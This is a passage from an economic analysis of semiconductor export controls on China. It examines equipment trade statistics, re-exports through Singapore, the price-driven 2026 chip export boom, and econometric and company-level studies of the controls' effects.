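*Tracing the Import Sources of Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Lotze, 2024), a U.S. International Trade Commission briefing, puts the United States' share of world equipment exports in 2023 at 17%, or $20 billion. Japan and the Netherlands had 21% each, which implies about $25 billion each, and Singapore had 18%, or about $21 billion. Their shares of the world's total goods exports were smaller, at roughly 3% for Japan, 4% for the Netherlands, 2% for Singapore and 8.5% for the United States. The imports in the table come from David and Stewart, whose selection of codes may differ somewhat from Lotze's, so the balances are approximate.

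| Country | Equipment exports, 2023, $ billion | Equipment imports, 2023, $ billion | Balance, $ billion | RCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 25 | 6.4 | +18 | 7 |
| Netherlands | 25 | 7.1 | +18 | 5 |
| Singapore | 21 | 8.4 | +13 | 9 |
| United States | 20 | 12.3 | +8 | 2 |

The measure shows where companies assemble and ship chipmaking equipment, not who has the technology to design it. It gives Singapore the strongest advantage of the four and the United States the weakest, even though three of the five leading toolmakers are American. Two of these, Applied Materials and KLA, manufacture in Singapore. The measure is useful to a government that wants to know whose laws can stop a shipment.

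The trade balance is just as easy to misread, because a large deficit under heading 8486 often means that a country is expanding its fabs, and the resulting chip exports appear later under 8542. The biggest importers of equipment in 2023 after China were Taiwan, with $28.0 billion, and South Korea, with $20.1 billion. Taiwan's fabs use foreign machines to make the advanced chips that other countries import. China's deficit also partly reflects fab expansion, although its fabs mostly make less advanced chips.

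Chip trade balances can also shift with prices and export destinations, even when fabs neither gain nor lose machines. TrendForce reports that Taiwan's trade with China has fallen into deficit because US controls redirect more of its semiconductors to the United States. South Korea went from a $764 million deficit with China in December 2025 to a $3.8 billion surplus in May 2026, largely because memory chips had become so expensive, according to Lee (2026) in the *South China Morning Post*.

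Supplier concentration shows how far a buyer depends on a few countries. The usual measure is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

In 2023 Japan supplied 26% of China's equipment imports, the Netherlands 18%, Singapore 16% and the United States 14%. With the smaller suppliers included, the concentration index H is about 0.155. Dividing 1 by H gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would be just as concentrated, which is about six and a half. This overall figure makes supply look more diversified than it is, because a fab can't use an etching machine in place of a lithography machine, so the index has to be calculated separately for each type. In lithography, the Netherlands and Japan have 79% and 17% of world sales, which gives an H of about 0.65, or the equivalent of one and a half suppliers. EUV lithography has only one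 supplier, so its H is 1.

Import dependence needs a figure that customs offices don't collect, the sales of domestic toolmakers in their own market:

import dependence = imports / (imports + domestic sales by domestic makers)

이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, a report in the South Korean trade paper ETNews, cites Chinese estimates that domestic makers accounted for about 23% of the money Chinese companies spent on new equipment and about 35% of the equipment installed. Imports therefore made up 77% of spending and 65% of installed equipment. When the domestic share is rising, it should be lower in installed equipment than in new purchases, because installed equipment includes older machines. It is most likely higher here because the installed figure counts machines rather than money, and Chinese makers tend to supply the cheaper tools. Both measures count a Chinese machine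 as fully domestic even if it is built around a Japanese pump or a German lens.

### One trade flow, recorded twice

Mirror statistics can be used to check these figures, because the exporting and importing countries each record the same shipment. The totals for 2023 nearly match, with China reporting $42.5 billion of equipment imports and other countries reporting $42.3 billion of equipment exports to China. In David and Stewart's comparison, the figures for individual suppliers match much less closely.

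| Supplier, 2023 | Imports recorded by China, $ billion | Exports recorded by the supplier, $ billion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 11.1 | 11.1 | 0 |
| Netherlands | 7.5 | 6.8 | +0.7 |
| Singapore | 6.9 | 9.0 | −2.1 |
| United States | 5.9 | 5.3 | +0.6 |
| South Korea | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Malaysia | 2.0 | 0.7 | +1.3 |
| Taiwan | 1.9 | 1.3 | +0.6 |
| Israel | 1.1 | 0.5 | +0.6 |

Singapore recorded $2.1 billion more in chipmaking equipment exports to China than China recorded in imports from Singapore. Hong Kong, which makes hardly any such equipment, recorded $2.4 billion in exports to China, far more than China recorded in imports from Hong Kong. David and Stewart conclude that some of these exports are probably re-exports, meaning goods that arrive from a third country and leave again.

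If an American company builds a machine in Malaysia, trucks it to Singapore and sends it on to Shanghai, Malaysia records an export to Singapore, and Singapore records an export to China. Chinese customs classifies imports by country of origin, so it records an import from Malaysia. The machine is counted once in China's total imports and once in the exporters' combined total for China, so the totals agree. But compared with China's figures by country, Singapore's exports to China are too high and Malaysia's are too low.

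China recorded about $3.8 billion more in imports from the Netherlands, the United States, Malaysia, Taiwan and Israel combined than those exporters recorded in exports to China. Singapore and Hong Kong recorded up to $4.5 billion more in exports to China than China recorded in imports from them. Most of the goods missing from the first group's export records could therefore have passed through Singapore and Hong Kong, though the similar totals don't prove that any particular machine did.

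Valuation explains a smaller part of the gap. Importers usually include freight and insurance in the recorded price and exporters leave them out, so import figures should be slightly higher for every supplier. Japan and South Korea show no gap, which suggests that freight adds little to the price of these expensive machines. Internal pricing may matter more. A company can sell a machine to its own regional subsidiary at one price, and the subsidiary can sell it to the fab at a higher one. The country of manufacture then records the first price and China the second. Shipping time also creates differences, since a machine that leaves in December may arrive in January. When deliveries are rising at the end of the year, as Dutch deliveries were in 2023, this delay should make the exporter's figure larger. China's figure for Dutch machines is larger instead, so something else must have outweighed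 the delay.

Singapore produces chipmaking equipment as well as re-exporting it. The $6.9 billion that China itself attributed to Singapore consists mainly of machines made or finished there. This production has kept growing. In 2025, by Nikkei Asia's narrower count, China imported a record $5.7 billion of equipment from Singapore and a record $3.4 billion from Malaysia, whose total more than doubled in a year. Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, told Nikkei Asia that the main reason for the growth was American toolmakers expanding factories in the region to serve customers outside the United States. Lam Research, for example, is building large capacity in Malaysia.

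Company revenue shows the size of the distortion. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA earned nearly $19 billion from China in their 2025 financial years, more than nine times the $2 billion of direct imports from the United States. Even if American companies had made every machine imported from Singapore and Malaysia, the three countries together would account for only $11.1 billion. The rest has to come from parts, services, goods under other customs codes and factories elsewhere, as well as from differences between financial and calendar years. The fall in direct imports is therefore a very poor measure of American withdrawal from the Chinese market.

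Shipping documents can include company names, which customs totals lack, but they also have gaps. Lotze used bills of lading, the contracts that accompany sea freight, to trace the equipment that Intel, Micron, Texas Instruments and TSMC brought into the United States. The traced imports totaled only $2 billion over five years, 81% of it from Japan. American bills of lading are public only for sea freight, and ASML's machines travel by plane, so Intel's recent purchases from ASML are missing. The study also found that two-thirds of what TSMC's Arizona subsidiary imported from Taiwan came from Murata Machinery, a Japanese company with operations there. As with Singapore, but on a smaller scale, the exporting country was not the supplier's home country.

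### What the codes miss

Besides chipmaking equipment, heading 8486 includes machines for making solar cells, which are also semiconductor devices, and machines for making displays, which have their own subheading, 8486.30. David and Stewart leave that subheading out, but they can't remove solar machines from the other subheadings or display parts from 8486.90. The error probably matters more for China's exports than for its imports. Chinese companies are the world's largest makers of solar manufacturing equipment, so China has little need to import it, and a rise in Chinese exports under 8486 could easily come from solar machines.

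Heading 8486 also leaves out some chipmaking equipment. Inspection machines like those KLA sells fall under 9031.41, a code for optical instruments, and electrical testers fall under 9030.82. Vacuum pumps have their own code because many industries use them. Analysts who follow only 8486 therefore miss equipment that is becoming more important for AI. SEMI, the industry's trade association, reports that worldwide sales of test equipment rose 55% in 2025 as AI chips and HBM required more testing. Sales of all chipmaking equipment reached a record $135 billion that year.

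The worst fault of customs statistics for studying export controls is that a restricted machine and an unrestricted one can share a code. An immersion DUV machine that has needed a Dutch licence since 2024 enters China under the same lithography codes as an older machine that needs none. If a fab loses access to $100 million of restricted machines and spends the money on unrestricted ones, the import total doesn't change, even though the fab is less able to make AI chips. The average price of imported lithography machines gives some indication of the shift, since more advanced machines cost more. But the average also rises when ASML raises its prices or when a fab buys fewer of the cheapest models.

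Value and quantity are difficult to separate for all of this equipment. A single EUV machine costs as much as many cleaning tools, so a count of machines means little. Value is also an imperfect measure, because Silverado reports it in US dollars while Japanese companies often set prices in yen. When the yen weakens, the same Japanese machine costs fewer dollars, so the recorded value of China's imports from Japan can fall even though its fabs receive just as many machines.

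Customs totals don't identify the fab that receives a machine either, so they include the large purchases made by Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese plants. TrendForce's *Memory Giants' China Investments Soar in 2025* (2026) reports that Samsung raised investment in its Xi'an plant by 67.5% in 2025, and that SK Hynix put more than 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) into its plants in Wuxi and Dalian. Statistics by province help a little, because they separate imports to Shaanxi, where Xi'an is, from imports to Shanghai. But Shanghai has both advanced and ordinary fabs, so a concentration of imports there doesn't show which kind is expanding.

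Finally, customs statistics count a machine in full in the month it arrives, even if it goes into a warehouse. Equipment makers describe Chinese customers buying ahead of their needs, so a surge in imports may come a year or more before any rise in output. It may lead to no rise at all if the fab lacks another machine that it needs for the same process. A later fall in imports doesn't necessarily mean that production is falling, because a fab that bought three years' worth of machines in one year will import less afterwards even as its production grows.

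### The chip export boom of 2026

Chip exports (heading 8542) seem to offer a more direct test, since they measure what fabs make rather than what they buy. China's chip exports rose 26.8% in 2025 to a record $201.9 billion, according to Caixin Global's *Chips Drive China's Electronics Exports* (2026). They grew much faster in 2026, reaching $256.75 billion in the first eight months and $39.59 billion in October, 137.1% more than in October 2025, according to customs data reported in Global Times' *China's foreign trade rises 20% in first 10 months of 2026* (2026).

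Judging by these figures alone, export controls do not appear to be holding China's chip industry back. *China's semiconductor exports surge 103.9% in Jan-Aug* (Ma, 2026) quotes the Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang, who accepts that the AI boom had tightened memory supply but gives more weight to China's own progress: new fabs, a more complete supply chain and better manufacturing processes that lower costs.

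If Xiang were right, China should be shipping many more chips. The growth in value is the product of the growth in quantity and the growth in average price:

1 + value growth = (1 + quantity growth) × (1 + price growth)

中财网's *AI出口贡献近四成增长 芯片涨价驱动但明年趋缓* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, states that in October the average chip price rose by 143.0% and the number of chips fell by 2.4%. Multiplying 2.430 by 0.976 gives 2.37, which matches the growth in value. The price rise therefore accounts for slightly more than the whole increase in value. In the next table, the prices for January–February and March are calculated from the other two columns.

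| Exports, 2026 against 2025 | Value | Quantity | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, January–February | +72.6% | +13.7% | +52% |
| Five Asian exporters, March | +80.7% | +28.3% | +41% |
| China, October | +137.1% | −2.4% | +143.0% |

The first row uses figures from *China claims chip exports nearly doubled to $177 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Early in the year, about a quarter of the growth came from larger shipments (measured in logarithms, so that the contributions of volume and price add up to the total). By October, larger shipments no longer contributed. In *同比大涨35.2%！10月出口继续高位运行* (张, 2026), Wen Bin, chief economist at China Minsheng Bank, said that high prices had begun to hold back demand.

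The second row comes from Oxford Economics' *Asia Chip Export Index* (2026), which combines Taiwan, South Korea, mainland China, Japan and Singapore. The gap between value and volume was the widest on record across the region, so China was not unusual.

A good defense of Xiang's view is that the average price also rises when a country moves from cheap chips to expensive ones, even if no individual chip rises in price. China exported 179.44 billion chips in the first half of 2026 for $177.28 billion, or about 99 cents each. If a million of them had been AI processors at $10,000 each, they would have accounted for $10 billion, nearly 6% of the total value, but less than 0.001% of the number. In a simple split between price and quantity, almost all of that technological progress would appear as inflation.

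A price index that treats different types of chip separately deals with part of this objection. Global Trade Alert's *China's Manufactured Exports* (2026), by the trade economist Simon Evenett, uses a Törnqvist index. It takes the change in average price for each six-digit code and weights it by the code's average share of export value in the two periods:

ln P = Σ ½(s₀ + s₁) × ln(p₁ / p₀)

Here p₀ and p₁ are a code's average prices in the earlier and later periods, and s₀ and s₁ are its shares of value. A shift from cheap amplifiers to expensive memory no longer counts as a price rise, because the two have different codes. Evenett applied the index to eight codes for chips, computers and computer parts. In September 2026 their prices were 153% higher than a year earlier and shipment volume was 3% higher. Over the twelve months to September, prices rose 88% and volume 5%.

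The index still can't detect a shift within one code, such as from older memory to HBM. The best evidence for that is the price of a chip whose specification hasn't changed. Lee cites Morgan Stanley figures showing price rises of 682% for a standard 16-gigabyte DDR5 memory chip and 807% for NAND flash. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had moved production towards HBM for AI processors, which left less capacity for ordinary memory. Chinese manufacturers sell ordinary memory, so they could charge far more for the same goods. Price increases this large in identical products leave little for technological progress to explain.

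South Korea is a useful comparison because it exports a lot of memory and its domestic fabs face no equipment controls. Its chip exports rose 259.4% in October to $56.47 billion, according to Global Times' *South Korea's ICT exports to Chinese mainland, HK jump 213.1% in Oct* (2026). That is almost twice China's growth rate in the same month. Since exports grew in both countries, and faster in the one without controls, China's growth can't be evidence that it has overcome them. South Korea's faster growth isn't evidence that the controls worked either, because it may simply reflect a larger share of memory in its exports.

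Yicai Global's *China's Trade Growth Is Riding the Global AI Wave* (2026), by an economist at BOC International China, gives another argument for real improvement. It notes that the prices of China's chip exports rose faster than those of its chip imports in early 2026, and infers that Chinese chips had become more competitive in ways other than price. This could be true, but the same pattern would appear if memory made up more of China's chip exports than of its imports, because memory prices rose much faster than those of most other chips.

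China still imports more chips than it exports. In the first five months of 2026, chips were 8.1% of its exports and 18.9% of its imports, according to the article. Combined with the article's growth rates and trade surplus, these shares imply chip exports of roughly $140 billion and imports of $240 billion, a deficit of about $100 billion. Gao Shiwang, spokesman for the national chamber of commerce for machinery and electronics, told 张 that the growth in chip imports reflects the export boom more than domestic demand, because factories put imported chips into goods they sell abroad.

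Some of the exported chips aren't Chinese in any sense relevant to export controls. Under processing trade, a company imports finished dies, packages and tests them in China, and ships them out again, and customs records the full value both times. Exports also include chips from foreign-owned fabs, such as the large memory plants that Samsung and SK Hynix run in China. Chinese companies had only about 5% of the world memory market, according to MERICS, a German research institute on China. When memory prices rise, the value of the foreign-owned plants' exports rises too.

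AI processors are almost impossible to find in these statistics. Code 8542.31 covers washing machine controllers as well as the most powerful processors. Many AI processors also cross borders mounted on circuit boards or inside servers, under computer codes such as 8471.50 and 8473.30, which is why Evenett included those codes. The chips that matter most for China's own capacity don't appear at all, because they never cross a border. SMIC makes Ascend processors for Huawei, for example, and data centres in China install them. China's production of AI chips could therefore double without increasing its exports, or fall by half in a year when memory prices pushed exports to another record.

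## Statistical studies of trade and firms before and after the controls

China's imports of chipmaking equipment grew after the October 2022 rule, but customs totals can't show how much they would have grown without it. Economists try to estimate this with a method called difference-in-differences. They measure how much the restricted trade changed after a rule took effect, then subtract the change over the same months in similar trade that the rule didn't cover. If the two kinds of trade would have changed by different amounts even without the rule, the estimate is off by that difference.

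### The Joint Research Centre study

The fullest study of the countrywide controls is *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service. It examined monthly exports from January 2017 to August 2024 by seven economies: the United States, the European Union (counted as one), Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. It followed 32 six-digit customs codes, of which 17 cover equipment, 13 cover chips and related components, and two cover wafers. It counted Hong Kong and Macao as part of China.

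The study covers four rounds of US controls, which took effect in June 2020, August 2022, October 2022 and November 2023. Only the last two restricted equipment, and they applied to five of the 17 equipment codes. The study leaves out additions to the Entity List.

The paper also places the HBM restrictions and about 140 Entity List additions in the November 2023 round, but both were part of the December 2024 package. The mistake doesn't change the estimates, because the data stop in August 2024. For the same reason, the estimates can't reflect any effect of the HBM controls.

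Bonnet and colleagues use a triple difference, which compares the change in exports of restricted equipment with the change in exports of unrestricted goods, both for China and for other countries. Suppose that after a control, Japan's exports of restricted equipment to China rise by 80%, while its exports of unrestricted goods to China rise by 20%. Restricted exports have then grown by a factor of 1.8 / 1.2 = 1.5 relative to unrestricted ones. But restricted equipment may be selling well everywhere. If Japan's exports of it to other countries rise by 20% while its exports of unrestricted goods to them stay flat, the factor elsewhere is 1.2. Dividing 1.5 by 1.2 gives 1.25, so the estimated effect specific to China is a 25% increase.

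The regression does this for all products, destinations and months together:

Y(o,d,p,t) = exp[β × Post(t) × China(d) × Target(p) + a(o,d,p) + b(o,p,t) + c(o,d,t)] × error

Y is the value of exports of product p from exporter o to destination d in month t. The three variables multiplied by β are each 0 or 1, and all equal 1 only for a restricted product going to China after the control. The terms a, b and c are fixed effects, which account for influences that the study doesn't measure directly. The usual level of each trade flow is captured by a. Anything that changes an exporter's sales of a product to all destinations, such as a new factory, is captured by b, and anything that changes its sales of all products to one destination, such as an exchange rate, is captured by c.

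Because β is part of an exponent, the percentage change is 100 × (e^β − 1). The coefficient for US chip exports is −0.243, which corresponds to a 21.6% decrease. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Exports to China | Estimated change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| US chips | −21.6% | −39% to 0% |
| US equipment | +19% | −5% to +49% |
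| Other exporters' chips | 0% | −12% to +14% |
| Other exporters' equipment | +66.2% | +38% to +100% |
| EU equipment | +139% | +84% to +211% |
| Singapore equipment | +94% | +31% to +186% |
| Japan equipment | +65% | +25% to +117% |
| Taiwan equipment | −37.7% | −55% to −14% |

The fall in US chip exports is barely statistically significant at the 10% level, a lenient threshold. The change in US equipment exports is not significant, and its range of plausible values makes a large fall unlikely. The rise in other countries' equipment exports is much clearer. Bonnet and colleagues estimate that these exports were about $11.45 billion a year above their average before the controls. Changes for South Korea and Malaysia are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

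Taiwan was the exception, with falls of 37.7% in equipment and 25.8% in chips. The paper attributes this to Taiwan's close ties to the US chip industry, which expose its companies to the foreign direct product rule. This explanation is plausible, but the regression doesn't test it. Taiwan also sells little equipment to China, so a few cancelled orders could change the percentage substantially.

When the study separates the two rounds of controls that restricted equipment, it associates the October 2022 rule with a 28% rise in other countries' equipment exports and the November 2023 rule with a 74.2% rise. The second figure is based on less than a year of data, and on even less for Singapore and South Korea, whose data end in March 2024 and December 2023, respectively.

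The headline figure of 66.2% also depends on the type of regression. It comes from a Poisson model, which keeps months with no trade and gives more weight to large flows. A regression on the logarithm of exports, which weights small and large flows equally, gives a rise of 22.7%. A third method, designed for rules that start at different times, gives an average rise of about 22% over the first eleven months. All three methods show an increase, but a range of about 22% to 66% is a fairer summary than 66% alone.

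To compare the controls with ordinary trade policy, the paper converts its estimates into export taxes:

equivalent tax = −(proportional change in exports) / ε

Here ε is the trade elasticity, the percentage by which exports fall when their cost rises by 1%. With ε set at 5, the drop in US chip exports matches a tax of 4.3%, and the rise in other countries' equipment exports matches a subsidy of 13.2%. If ε is 3, the figures are 7.2% and 22.1%. These numbers are useful for scale, but a licence requirement, unlike a small tax, can stop sales of the best machines completely and leave the price of all others unchanged.

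### Did the controls cause the rise?

A later policy brief, *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), argues that unilateral controls may redirect supply chains rather than constrain them. In its account, Chinese fabs that could no longer rely on American machines turned to Europe and Japan. The estimates fit this account less well than they first appear to, because if buyers had simply switched suppliers, American sales should have fallen as others rose, and the study finds no significant fall in US equipment exports.

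A boom in Chinese demand would produce the same pattern. China was building many fabs in 2023, and they needed machines from all suppliers. The fixed effects can't separate the controls from a demand boom that starts at the same time, because both affect particular products sold to China. The comparison goods don't help much, since the codes classed as equipment include fans, filters and heat exchangers, which many industries buy. A wave of fab construction would raise exports of etching machines far more than exports of fans.

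Bonnet and colleagues partly address this with a stricter regression that compares products only with others under the same four-digit customs heading. The coefficient for other countries' equipment drops from 0.508 to 0.313, which lowers the estimated increase from 66% to 37%. So a good part of the original estimate probably reflects demand for chipmaking goods in general. The 37% increase is still significant, though four-digit headings are broad enough that demand may also differ among products under the same heading.

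Hayakawa (2024), in *The Trade Effects of the US Export Control Regulations*, accounts for Chinese demand differently and finds the opposite result for the United States. He used about 27 million observations of exports from 36 countries between January 2018 and September 2023. He compared US exports of each product to China with other countries' exports of the same product to China, which removes the effect of any rise in demand that lifts all suppliers equally. By this measure, US exports under 8486.20 fell by 63% after October 2022, and the quantity of US processor exports fell by 56%.

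The two studies disagree less than these figures suggest. In the Joint Research Centre's estimates, US equipment exports rose by 19% and other countries' by 66%, so US exports fell by about 28% relative to those of competitors. Hayakawa also measures this relative change, which overstates the American loss if some of the lost sales went to the competitors in the comparison. He checked for this by treating Japan and the Netherlands separately, and the American estimate barely changed. However, the comparison group still includes Singapore and Malaysia, so machines that American toolmakers ship from their factories there count as competitors' exports.

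The controls therefore probably held back US exports during a boom. Neither study shows how much less equipment Chinese fabs obtained as a result.

#### The rush before the Dutch and Japanese rules

The timing of the increase suggests another explanation: Chinese fabs may have hurried to take delivery before Japan and the Netherlands enforced their own controls. In Bonnet and colleagues' month-by-month estimates, other countries' equipment exports are slightly below the comparison at first, then close to it. They jump to about double in the eighth month, which is around June 2023 counting from October 2022. Japan and the Netherlands had announced their controls that March but were not yet enforcing them.

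The paper uses the months before the controls as evidence that its comparison is sound. Exports eight months before the controls were 34% above the reference month, with a range that excludes zero, which contradicts the paper's statement that none of these months shows a significant difference. One such result in nine could easily be chance, and there is no upward trend before the controls. The eight-month delay between the American rule and the jump in exports is a more serious problem for the claim that the rule caused the jump.

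Hayakawa found no significant change in Dutch equipment exports to China when he treated the whole period after October 2022 as one. When he separated out the rush that began in April 2023, he found that Dutch exports were 61% lower than before October until April, then nearly quadrupled to about 49% above their level before October. Japan's exports showed no significant fall before April and then rose by 80%. In both countries the average price of a machine roughly doubled, while the number of machines exported didn't change significantly. Hayakawa suggests that buyers expected a shortage. They may also have been buying more advanced models while they still could.

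These purchases are in a sense an effect of export controls, since buyers were reacting to rules they expected. But stockpiling brings later purchases forward, so an estimate that ends during the rush overstates the lasting increase. The Joint Research Centre's figures also mix the effects of the American and allied rules. The 139% figure for the EU can't be the effect of American controls alone, because the Dutch government announced and introduced its own controls within the same months.

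*The Trade Effects of Export Control Regulations in Japan*, by Hayakawa, Kimura and Yamanouchi, compares Japan's exports to China with its exports to 42 countries for which Japanese companies can use a general licence. Taken literally, the estimates imply that the controls increased exports of chipmaking equipment to China by 21% after they were announced and by 75% between the start of enforcement and December 2023.

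The changes in trade varied by type of machine. Japan's export statistics have a single code for all this equipment, so the study also used China's more detailed import codes. After enforcement, imports from Japan of machines for physical vapour deposition, which coats wafers with vaporised material, fell by 65%, while imports under one of the two lithography codes rose fivefold. The study suggests that these lithography machines were older, unrestricted models that China may use to make power chips for electric cars. Imports from the Netherlands under the other lithography code rose about sixfold after September 2023, because ASML could keep shipping DUV machines until the end of the year.

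The November 2023 American rule took effect while buyers were trying to beat a Dutch deadline, which probably explains part of the 74.2% that the Joint Research Centre associates with the rule. Even China's eight-digit trade codes mix restricted and unrestricted machines, so estimates of the controls' effects are usually too close to zero. Finding no effect for a code therefore doesn't mean that China kept importing the restricted machines it covers.

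Using more detailed product codes has not settled the question. Fukao, Hayakawa and colleagues matched the products under US control to ten-digit export codes and compared the change in exports to China with the change in exports elsewhere from 2017 to 2021. They did not find the effect they had expected. However, their study period ends before the October 2022 rule, at a time when most controls on chipmaking still applied to named companies.

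### Suppliers and customers of listed companies

Company records are better than customs codes for studying the Entity List because they show who trades with whom. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) identified 732 Chinese organisations on the Entity List and two related US lists, then matched them with FactSet, a commercial database of suppliers and customers. The match produced 92 listed Chinese companies and 358 American suppliers, 176 of which had a relationship with a listed company around the time of the listing.

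The study follows each supplier for three years before and after its customer's listing. It compares the supplier with similarly sized American companies in the same industry that also export to China but whose customers BIS had not listed. It never uses companies affected by an earlier listing as the comparison for a later one, which avoids a known source of bias when listings happen at different times.

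American suppliers pulled back from China more than the law required. They ended 50-75% more relationships with Chinese customers, even excluding the listed companies, and formed 60-68% fewer new ones. The researchers suggest that suppliers feared an unlisted customer might pass goods to a listed one or soon join the list. Suppliers did not make up the loss with new customers in the United States or allied countries within three years.

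Shares in affected suppliers immediately lost 2.5% relative to what market movements would predict, reducing market value by an average of $857 million per company and $130 billion in total. These losses reflect investors' expectations rather than lost sales. The suppliers' revenue, profits and employment later fell compared with similar companies, but their capital spending did not fall significantly.

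The data call for some caution because FactSet relies on filings, websites and press releases, so a supplier that stops mentioning a listed customer can look like one that has stopped selling to it. The main estimates also exclude 17 of 156 cases because the first listing had not produced the company's sharpest fall in share price. This selects for companies that the listing hurt, although the results were similar, if noisier, with those cases included. The sample covers suppliers of all kinds, including those that sell telecoms parts, so the percentages don't apply specifically to chipmaking equipment.

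Listed Chinese companies replaced some of the supply they had lost. They formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers, and their existing suppliers outside the United States earned more revenue after the listing. This is stronger evidence of supplier switching than the trade data, because it follows the same customers before and after the listing.

Sales by other countries don't always rise after the United States imposes controls. *Supply Chain Decoupling* (Ando, Hayakawa and Kimura, 2024) found no clear sign of decoupling in sector-level trade, but did find effects from specific US controls. The United States listed Huawei in 2019 and in 2020 cut it off from advanced chips made abroad with US technology. According to Hayakawa, Japan's exports to China of advanced products used in making smartphones fell significantly after the 2020 rule, but its exports of chipmaking materials and equipment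 rose after the United States listed SMIC that December.

The results plausibly differ because the listings affected the two buyers differently. Huawei lost the processors for its phones, so it needed fewer Japanese parts to go with them. SMIC could still make chips and had a reason to buy machines elsewhere. Hayakawa and Ito, in *The ripple beyond borders*, also found the Huawei effect in company data. They matched 17 Japanese suppliers to Huawei with similar Japanese companies and compared the two groups from 2016 to 2021. The suppliers' exports to China fell in 2020, and those that spent heavily on research still exported less to unaffiliated Chinese customers in 2021, perhaps because their parts were harder to adapt for another buyer. Their total sales held steady or grew.

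The SMIC listing also changed which machines the United States sold to China. Hayakawa found no significant change in the value of US equipment exports after the listing, but the average price fell by 44% and the quantity rose by 88%. American companies sold more of the cheaper machines, as one would expect from a rule that blocked only items "uniquely required" for 10 nm and below.

### Innovation by the companies affected

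Controls might push Chinese companies to develop what they can't buy, or slow them down by taking away the tools they need for research. Bonnet and colleagues cite work by Anwar and colleagues finding that listed Chinese companies that relied on US imports innovated more after the controls, while their American suppliers innovated less. More innovation doesn't necessarily mean that a company is catching up, because a toolmaker counts as innovative even if it spends years inventing its own version of a machine that is available elsewhere and that its customers could buy before.

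CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found no substantial evidence that the controls had harmed innovation at 30 leading chip companies in the United States and allied countries. It examined their research spending, patent filings and earnings calls since 2017. These are the industry's largest companies, and demand was very strong in those years, so they may have been able to absorb a loss that smaller suppliers could not. Rising research budgets also don't show how much more the companies would have spent with full access to the Chinese market.

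There is even less evidence on the finances of listed Chinese companies. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) notes this scarcity and estimates the controls' effects using a large sample from Moody's Orbis, a database of company accounts. Accounts can show whether a chipmaker lost money, but one with generous state support can report healthy finances and still produce few working chips.

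### From trade to AI chips

The extra $11.45 billion of equipment would equip roughly one new fab, based on the IAPS figures in the first section. An export total can't show whether the machines went to SMIC's 7 nm lines or to a fab that makes 28 nm chips for cars, where they would add nothing to China's production of AI chips.

A drop in US chip exports reduces what China can buy and use, but not what its fabs can make. US export figures are also a poor guide to trade in AI processors, since TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Hayakawa examined Taiwan's exports under the customs code that includes graphics processors, and found that exports to China rose by about 26% in value and 40% in quantity after the United States restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100 in August 2022. He attributes the increase to the A800 and H800, slower versions that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. Because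 these chips were less capable, it is uncertain whether the total computing power exported to China rose or fell.

Using TechInsights data, Bonnet and colleagues also found that China's share of world chip output rose sharply during 2023. They attribute the rise to new fabs that the government had supported for years. This is reasonable evidence against a general collapse in Chinese chipmaking, but the figure combines all kinds of chips. They acknowledge that judging the effect on China's most advanced production would require data for each node.

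Their trade data also end in August 2024, which is too early to link machines to output, because many of the machines Chinese fabs bought in the rush of late 2023 would have contributed little to production by then.

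## Company accounts and the market share of Chinese toolmakers

Listed toolmakers publish how much they earn from customers in China, wherever they built the machines, whereas customs data record where a machine comes from. The accounts also cover research spending and servicing, and each quarter executives answer investors' questions about orders. Misleading investors is illegal, so these answers deserve some trust, although executives also want to protect the share price.

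Like customs data, company accounts don't show what the machines are for. Revenue from China includes sales to Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants there, and suppliers don't normally break it down by process node.

### Suppliers' revenue after the controls

CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* compares the accounts of the six largest suppliers from 2016 to 2024, using estimates for 2024. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are American, ASML is Dutch, and Tokyo Electron and Advantest, which makes test machines, are Japanese. The three American companies' revenue grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year, including the years after the SMIC listing and the October 2022 rule. ASML and the two Japanese companies also did better in China than elsewhere. In their 2025 financial years, the American companies still earned nearly $19 billion from China, a little under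 a third of their revenue.

CSIS also divided the American companies' equipment sales in China by US equipment exports to China. The ratio was 1.1 in 2016, 1.5 in 2020 and 3.1 in 2024, so by 2024 roughly two-thirds of what these companies sold to Chinese fabs came from outside the United States, partly because early controls applied only to exports from US soil. In 2020 KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, told investors that he understood a new rule to affect machines from the company's California factory. KLA also had factories in Israel and Singapore. Supplying China from outside the United States helps to explain how American companies' Chinese revenue kept growing despite the steep relative fall in US exports that Hayakawa found.

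The controls may have reduced suppliers' sales even though their revenue grew. Part of China's lead came from weak sales elsewhere, and ASML described its mainstream DUV business outside China as weak even in 2025. Chinese fabs also bought a different mix of machines. CSIS argues that the controls moved orders for advanced tools to other countries and left China buying more tools for older nodes. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, made a similar point in July 2024, when he said the company forecasts sales from world demand for wafers, wherever fabs make them. The argument works for advanced chips, since TSMC or Samsung can build the fab that SMIC can't, but it is weaker for older nodes, where CSIS notes that fear of Chinese overcapacity has made companies elsewhere wary of investing.

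### Stockpiling, and ASML's sales up to 2026

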